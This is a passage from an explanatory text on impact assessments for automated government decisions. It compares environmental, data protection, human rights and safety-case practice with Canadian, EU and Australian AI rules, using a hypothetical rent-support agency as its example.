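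Fewer legal duties would apply in other jurisdictions, but the good-practice steps would be the same. The Canadian, British and Colorado rules described here set no deadline for reporting a wrong automated decision to a regulator, although the British data protection rules have the same three-day limit for reporting data breaches. In Colorado, the developer must notify its customers of material updates, so an agency covered by the law would at least know that the software had changed.

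The letter to the households should make clear that the agency made the mistake and that the tenant doesn't need to appeal. It should give the amount and date of the payment, a direct phone number and a paragraph the tenant can show the landlord. The agency shouldn't write to landlords without the tenant's consent, because some landlords don't know that their tenants receive support. If a letter comes back or nobody answers the phone, an official should visit, because households that have already lost their homes are among the most likely to miss both the letter and the call.

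## Comparison with environmental, privacy, human rights and safety assessment

The US Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969, and governments have since used its model of impact assessment in many other fields. Anyone assessing an autonomous system can learn from older practices, especially environmental assessment, data protection assessment, human rights assessment and the safety case.

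In Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), Moss and colleagues compare five kinds of impact assessment and find ten components in all of them:

- a source of legitimacy, usually a law
- an actor who must answer for the project, and a forum that can question the actor and impose consequences
- an event that triggers the assessment
- a time frame
- public access to the documents
- public consultation
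- a method
- assessors
- impacts
- harms and redress

Each component can fail. If the actor and the forum belong to the same institution, as with Australia's approving officers, nobody outside that institution can make it change anything. An outside forum may also be too weak, like the EU authority that receives Article 27 results but doesn't have to approve them.

Moss and colleagues also distinguish harms from impacts, which organisations measure as stand-ins for harm. In a hiring program, for example, the impact may be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is that someone unfairly misses out on a job. For the rent-support agency, the 3 per cent error rate is an impact and an eviction is a harm.

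Software can do harm while working exactly as specified. Suppose the law stops rent support on the day a tenant starts a job, although the first wage arrives a month later. The system applies the rule correctly, and some tenants fall behind with the rent. An assessor who only counts errors will miss this harm, because the agency will find nothing wrong in the decisions it samples for errors.

### Environmental assessment: alternatives and public comment

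In 2014 the oil company Anadarko wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on 1,840 acres of federal land in Wyoming. It hired consultants, who recorded the state of the air, soil and water and looked for vulnerable species and historic remains. They graded the likely impacts by severity and suggested ways to reduce them. They compared the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. The Bureau of Land Management, which had to decide on the permit, published the results and let anyone comment, as Data & Society describes.

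The comparison with alternatives is easy to apply to software. The rent-support agency could compare three ways of handling its 30,000 reductions and stops:

- Officials decide them all. At their earlier error rate of 4 per cent, they would make about 1,200 wrong decisions a year.
- The system decides them as it does now and makes about 900.
- The system decides them after the developers have fixed the four-weekly fault, and makes about 540.

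The difference between the first two may be due to chance, but the list still shows that the agency would be wrong to launch before fixing the fault. An assessment that describes only the chosen system can't show this.

Public comment is harder to transfer from environmental assessment to AI systems. People who live near a planned wind turbine know that it will affect them, but a tenant paid every four weeks has no reason to suspect that the software will mishandle their pay date. An open invitation to comment may therefore bring few useful replies. The agency would learn more by asking tenants' groups and debt advisers to describe unusual households, then running those cases through a test copy of the software.

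Public comment also depends on rules that a government can change. The US government withdrew its common regulations for environmental assessments in 2025, and several agencies no longer have to invite comments on a draft.

### Data protection assessment: a regulator to consult

Under Article 35 of the GDPR, an organisation describes how it will use personal data, explains why that use is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to people and its safeguards against them. It must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the people whose data it will use.

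Article 36 of the GDPR also requires organisations to consult the regulator before starting if the assessment shows that the risk would remain high despite the safeguards. The regulator then has eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases, to give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law. It can also use its other powers, including the power to impose a ban. This gives it a chance to stop a system before anyone loses money, which Article 27 of the AI Act does not expressly provide.

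The weakness is that the organisation itself decides whether the remaining risk is high, so one that is too optimistic about its safeguards avoids the regulator, the body most likely to correct it. For example, if the rent-support agency believes that its complaints line will correct every error within a month, it may rate the risk as moderate and never contact the regulator.

Canadian federal institutions send completed privacy assessments to the Privacy Commissioner for review, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Completed Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), which also links to public summaries of the office's own assessments. The GDPR doesn't require publication, and Data & Society points out that a company can withhold an assessment that makes it look bad.

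### Human rights assessment: severity for the person harmed

A company usually commissions a human rights assessment from an outside firm, which interviews the people affected. Nike commissioned one after allegations of child labour in its supply chain. These assessments often come after the harm, and the company that pays for one may decide which findings to act on and whether to publish them.

The main strength of human rights impact assessments is how they judge severity. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights use three criteria: how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether anyone can restore them to their earlier position. A project's profit doesn't make the harm less severe.

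Two households that each wrongly lose $600 a month can be harmed differently. One may have savings to cover the rent. The other may include a child who needs dialysis at home, and be unable to move to a shelter because the equipment won't fit. The agency's accounts would show the same loss for both. The agency could learn about such differences by interviewing all 45 households in its error sample that received wrong decisions. That is too few to estimate how often each harm occurs, but enough to find some harms the team hadn't thought of.

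The assessment under Article 27 of the EU AI Act draws on both human rights and data protection practice. The European Parliament secured it in negotiations, according to Mantelero (2024) in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. The Commission's original proposal stressed fundamental rights but, in his view, didn't build them properly into its approach to risk.

The AI Act is a compromise between product safety and human rights assessment. It is mainly a product safety law, and it allows some risk in return for the benefits of innovation. Human rights assessment leaves less room for that trade-off. Mantelero calls the design of models for identifying and assessing risks to rights the "elephant in the room" of the Act, because there is little experience of such assessments for AI. An agency could therefore complete all six items in Article 27 and still have no sound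 way to decide whether 18 evictions a year are acceptable.

### The safety case: a claim that others can attack

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers first list the hazards and analyse how each could arise, for example with failure mode and effects analysis. They then divide the claim that the system is acceptably safe into smaller claims and attach evidence to each.

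Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The regulator has to accept the case before the operator can run the installation.

The rent-support agency could claim that a fault in the nightly run will wrongly stop support for no more than 600 households before an official steps in. This claim would depend on two smaller ones.

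1. The payment system never carries out more than 200 reductions and stops a night. As evidence, the agency submits 2,000 stops to a test copy and confirms that it holds back 1,800.
2. Someone notices any serious fault within three nights. As evidence, the agency points to the alarm, which goes off when the nightly total reaches 153.

A critic can now look for a fault that the alarm would miss. For example, a tax file might arrive with its rows shifted, so that the software attaches each income to the next household on the list. The software might still stop about 120 payments a night, as usual, but for the wrong households, so the alarm would not go off. After five nights the fault would have affected 600 households, and on the sixth the agency's claim would be false.

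Fixing this takes little work. An official who checks two of the previous night's stops every morning will immediately notice a fault that affects nearly all of them. If a questionnaire had asked whether the agency monitors its system, the agency could have cited the alarm as a sufficient answer.

But a safety case can also have little substance. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An independent review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the safety case had left about 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved. The people preparing it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years. They treated the document as a formality, and the outside adviser didn't stop them.

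### The practices side by side

The last column covers the Canadian, Australian and EU rules on AI described earlier.

| | Environmental | Data protection (GDPR) | Human rights | Safety case | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the scope? | A project and its alternatives | A use of personal data | The people whose rights a business affects | The hazards of one system in one setting | A system's use, its user or its role in decisions |
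| How do assessors estimate harm? | Field measurements, compared with no project | Likelihood and severity of risks to people | Interviews, with severity judged for the person | Hazard analysis, tests and an argument | Points, ratings or written answers |
| Who checks? | The permitting agency and the public | The data protection officer, and the regulator if high risk remains | Often only the company that paid | The regulator, in some industries | A peer reviewer in Canada from Level II, an approving officer in Australia; the EU authority receives the results |
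| What do they publish? | The full statement, as a rule | Nothing compulsory | Whatever the company chooses | Usually little | Canada: final results. EU: a summary from public bodies |
| Does anyone return? | Sometimes, but rarely to test the forecast | When the risk changes | Often not | At set intervals and after major changes | Canada: scheduled updates. EU: when the facts change |

The EU summary comes from Article 49 of the AI Act rather than Article 27. Public bodies must register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database, and the entry includes a summary of the assessment's findings. The public can read most entries, though not those on policing and migration.

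### What is worth borrowing

The safety case is the most useful of these assessments for a system that acts alone, because the agency has to show in advance why its safeguards will be enough. If the agency makes a numerical claim, outsiders can test it, and the agency has a clear reason to stop using the system if the number is wrong.

Writing a full safety case for every small program would waste effort. The agency could write one only for its two or three worst outcomes, such as a large number of wrongful stops in one night. For an agent that manages files, the safety case might need only one claim, that the agent can't delete the only copy of anything. The evidence would be the agent's account settings and a test in which it tries to delete such a copy.

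The agency should compare the system with alternatives, including not using it, as environmental assessment does. This adds little work because the agency needs the same error rates anyway. Human rights assessment adds interviews with the households, which take longer but can change the severity rating.

A regulator with the power to refuse approval would be the most valuable feature, but the agency can't create one by itself. A government could require a regulator's approval for systems that stop people's income without human review. The objection is that approval would delay improvements. If the regulator needs fourteen weeks and an improved system would prevent 360 wrong decisions a year, about 97 households would receive avoidable wrong decisions during the wait. That may still be acceptable for a first launch, but not for every software correction, so an approval rule would need an exception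 for changes that only repair a known fault.

The agency shouldn't copy rules that allow an assessment to be kept secret. It can publish the error rate and the number of households affected without revealing what triggers a fraud check.

### Using one assessment in another

The EU has made it easier to reuse a data protection assessment in the fundamental rights assessment that Article 27 requires. The original Article 27(4) provided that if the data protection assessment already met one of the article's duties, the fundamental rights assessment would "complement" it. That left deployers unsure whether they had to write the same thing twice. The text the EU adopted in July 2026 lets deployers cross-refer to the relevant section of the data protection assessment or include the relevant part. The official template must offer both options where relevant. Deployers can reuse assessments made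 under the EU's separate data protection law for the police in the same way.

The permission covers only duties that the earlier document already meets. The agency must still carry out the fundamental rights assessment and address any required points that the earlier document leaves out. The table shows how this might work for rent support.

| What Article 27 asks for | What the data protection assessment may already contain | What the agency would probably have to add |
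|---|---|---|
| The process in which it uses the system | How data move from the tax record to the decision | Which decisions no person examines |
| How long and how often it will use the system | The period for which it uses the data | 200,000 cases a year, with a nightly run |
| The people likely to be affected | Tenants whose data it holds | Other people who live in the home |
| The specific risks of harm | Leaks, inaccurate data, unfair automated decisions | Eviction after a wrong calculation from accurate data |
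| Human oversight | A tenant's right to reach a person | Who can pause a class of decisions, and how fast |
| What happens if harm occurs | How to complain about the use of data | Back payments, compensation and help with housing |

A cross-reference to another document saves work, but if the agency later rewrites the section it cited, the authority may read something different from what the agency originally assessed. The authority may also lack the other document. The agency should therefore copy short passages into the new assessment and give the version and date of anything longer that it cites.

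Organisations can also reuse each other's work. Article 27(2) lets a deployer rely, in similar cases, on an earlier fundamental rights assessment or on one that the provider carried out. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) concluded from pilots of its assessment of fundamental rights and algorithms that government organisations should coordinate their assessments better, especially when several municipalities use the same algorithm. It also recommended exploring whether and how to align the Dutch method with Article 27.

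Thirty cities that buy the same rent software could share the description of the system, the known faults and the test cases, but each should make its own estimate of harm. In a city with many empty flats, a family that loses its home may find another within a week, while in an expensive city it may spend a year in a shelter. The cities will also have different numbers of officials who can correct errors.

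*AI Omnibus*, from the European civil society organisation ECNL, objects that the EU, in simplifying the AI Act, made substantive changes without a proper impact assessment or public consultation. That objection is about how the EU changed the law. The new Article 27(4) is itself sensible, because a team that can reuse its description of the data has more time to find out how many households the system will hurt.

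### What the published Canadian assessments show

Canada has the longest public record of assessments written specifically for automated decisions. Early on, departments had submitted only one, which was written by the Treasury Board, the body that runs the scheme (*Globe and Mail*, cited in Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*).

Kaye reports in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, written for the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, that Canadian institutions had published 22 algorithmic impact assessments by 2024. Nearly half came from the immigration department. The directive requiring the assessments then covered about 97 institutions, so at most about 14 of them had published any. The others did not necessarily break the rules, because some may have had no system within scope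 or only systems from before April 2020.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the first register of federal AI systems, which the government released in November 2025. The register had 409 entries from 42 departments and agencies, and 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use. Many of the 409 would need no assessment because they don't contribute to decisions about people, so dividing 22 by 409 would not measure compliance.

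Benoit Deshaies, who helps oversee the process at the Treasury Board's secretariat, told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years but varied in quality. IT departments often led the early ones, and he suggested that technical experts without a background in law or human rights may be poorly equipped for the task. He said departments produce more robust assessments when they work with his team, but they don't have to. He has a stake in the scheme's success, so his admission that quality varies is more credible than his view that it has improved.

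Kaye doesn't report any project that a department changed or stopped because of its assessment. This is weak evidence about whether assessments affect projects, because a department that drops a plan at the design stage may never publish a final result, and one that improves its plan publishes only the improved version. If departments published both their design-stage and pre-launch questionnaires, the answers could show the effects of assessment, such as an added safeguard or the removal of a system's power to refuse applications.

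### Trials with companies, students and public bodies

In 2020 Facebook's Open Loop programme asked ten European AI companies to apply a draft assessment for automated decisions to their own products. The companies found the exercise valuable, but wanted more detailed guidance and clearer definitions of the risks. The programme's report advised lawmakers to combine new assessments with existing ones, and the EU has since done something similar in Article 27(4) of the AI Act.

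The trial shows that companies can complete such an assessment and that some find it useful, but the programme didn't measure whether their customers suffered less harm. The ten companies had chosen to take part, and Facebook had an interest in how the EU would regulate AI.

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) reports a small experiment on how impact assessment forms affect the people who fill them in. Working in teams, 38 university students completed a form from the Canadian government, the US government or Microsoft for an imagined generative AI system. The experiment gave preliminary evidence that filling in a form can change how people see a system's risks and how much responsibility they think AI experts have for preventing harm. The students also doubted whether the forms would help anyone foresee and prevent harm. Project teams may change their views less readily than students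 because they have launch dates to meet.

Public bodies have also run trials. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* draws on its work on healthcare assessments with the NHS AI Lab, then part of England's health service. Under the institute's design, a developer who wanted access to a national collection of medical images would first complete an assessment, which a committee would consider before deciding on access. This gives the committee power because it controls access to images the developer needs. The institute considers such assessments useful, though it designed this one itself.

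In January 2025 the Catalan data protection authority published a model for the Article 27 assessment, which Mantelero helped develop, with examples of its use in fields such as education and health. The examples show that organisations can apply a rights-based method before the official template is final. Nobody can yet measure the effect of Article 27, because the duty doesn't start until December 2027.

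### Whether environmental forecasts came true

Environmental assessment is old enough for researchers to have compared its forecasts with what happened. Culhane (1987) examined 239 forecasts from 29 American impact statements. Few were clearly wrong, but many were so vague that hardly any result could have contradicted them.

Buckley (1991) tested Australian environmental impact forecasts that were precise enough to check and found an average accuracy of 44 per cent. Accuracy was 33 per cent where the real impact was worse than predicted and 53 per cent elsewhere, so the forecasts were least reliable where people most needed a warning. He could test only a small share of the forecasts because few projects had collected suitable measurements afterwards.

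Both studies are old, and predicting dust from a mine is different from predicting software errors. The rent-support agency's predictions are easier to check in one respect, because its decision log records every case, while a mining company has to install instruments. But the log is useful for this purpose only if the agency wrote a forecast specific enough to be proved wrong. "Moderate impact on some tenants" is too vague, but an auditor could use a new sample of 1,500 cases to check a forecast of "no more than 900 wrong reductions and stops in the first year, with an average correction time of four months".

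Timing is also a recurring problem. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review, found several studies in which officials carried out the assessment after the main policy decisions. In one study of health impact assessments, some results never reached the decision-makers because the assessors hadn't finished in time. Canada's design-stage questionnaire is a reasonable response, but some of the answers are guesses at that stage, so the second round before launch is essential.

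### Paperwork written by the party assessed

Critics argue that these assessments can become checklists that people complete for show, because the organisation that wants the system also describes it, rates its risks and declares the safeguards sufficient. Data & Society warns that when regulators let companies choose how to demonstrate compliance, the companies end up defining what counts as a good enough assessment.

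Das and colleagues see a related danger in Canada's register, which they found presents AI as a reliable tool and leaves out much of the human judgement, training and uncertainty involved in using it. A citizen can see that a system exists but gets little help in contesting what it does. Because they studied only the register's entries, their work shows what the government chose to disclose, not how well departments supervise their software.

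Supporters reply that outsiders can keep the process honest, through peer review, publication or audit. The evidence for each is limited.

**Peer review.** Canadian departments must publish the full peer review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into production, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Reviewers using *Complete the review checklist*, on the government's GCcollab wiki, check whether the documents support the answers and whether any discrepancies point to a different impact level. These checks could reveal that an agency reached its sixtieth mitigation point by claiming a safeguard it doesn't have.

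However, the directive requires no peer review at Level I, so a department that wrongly scores itself at that level avoids the expert who might have noticed the error. A central office could deal with this by sending a few randomly chosen Level I assessments to reviewers each year.

There is little evidence on how well the reviews work. *Shaping responsible AI in government*, from the University of Ottawa, explains that when the university's researchers helped to develop the process, they found nobody else doing this kind of review and had to look at privacy and environmental assessments and research ethics instead. A simple test would be to count how often a reviewer's comments led to a higher level or an extra safeguard. If this never happened in 50 reviews, the government would have good reason to change how departments choose reviewers.

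In at least one case, publishing assessments has helped people outside government. Will Tao, a Canadian immigration lawyer, told Kaye that the immigration department's assessments were his main public source on the automated systems that affect his clients. The department also published an analysis of effects by gender and age with its assessment of a tool that sorts work-permit applications from young people. The analysis showed that travel history, medical requests and country of origin influenced how the tool categorised applicants.

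A lawyer who knows this can look for the same factors in a client's file. But the department rarely released such analyses. Tao had asked for them before with little success, and he called their publication "unheard of". The example also depended on a specialist who knew what to look for, and most rent-support tenants don't have one. Tenants' groups would need money for expert advice to make similar use of an agency's assessment.

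**Outside audit.** The strongest evidence comes from Ontario, whose AI rules are separate from the federal directive. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined, among other things, how the province had approved 20 suppliers of software that writes doctors' notes. The bidding rules required every supplier to submit a threat risk assessment and a privacy impact assessment, but the province approved five that hadn't done so. Evaluators had also found mistakes, including invented information, in the notes from most of the approved suppliers' systems.

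Another system uses face recognition to verify people's identity for online services. The auditors found that the supplier had tested it on a sample that was too small and didn't represent Ontario's population, although the province's directive requires representative data. Some groups may therefore face more rejections or delays.

Self-assessment had left these failures uncorrected. An auditor with access to the files could see that required documents didn't exist, which readers of a public summary could not have known. The ministry accepted all five recommendations addressed to it, and the public procurement agency accepted four of its five and part of the fifth.

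An audit like this comes late, though, and covers only what the auditors choose to examine. This one also shows how little follow-up there was inside the government. Ontario had a procedure for tracking AI projects after a steering committee endorsed them, but the ministry hadn't yet decided who would do the tracking, by what rules or when. An auditor visiting the rent-support agency should therefore ask for the original forecast and compare it with a fresh sample of decisions from the log.
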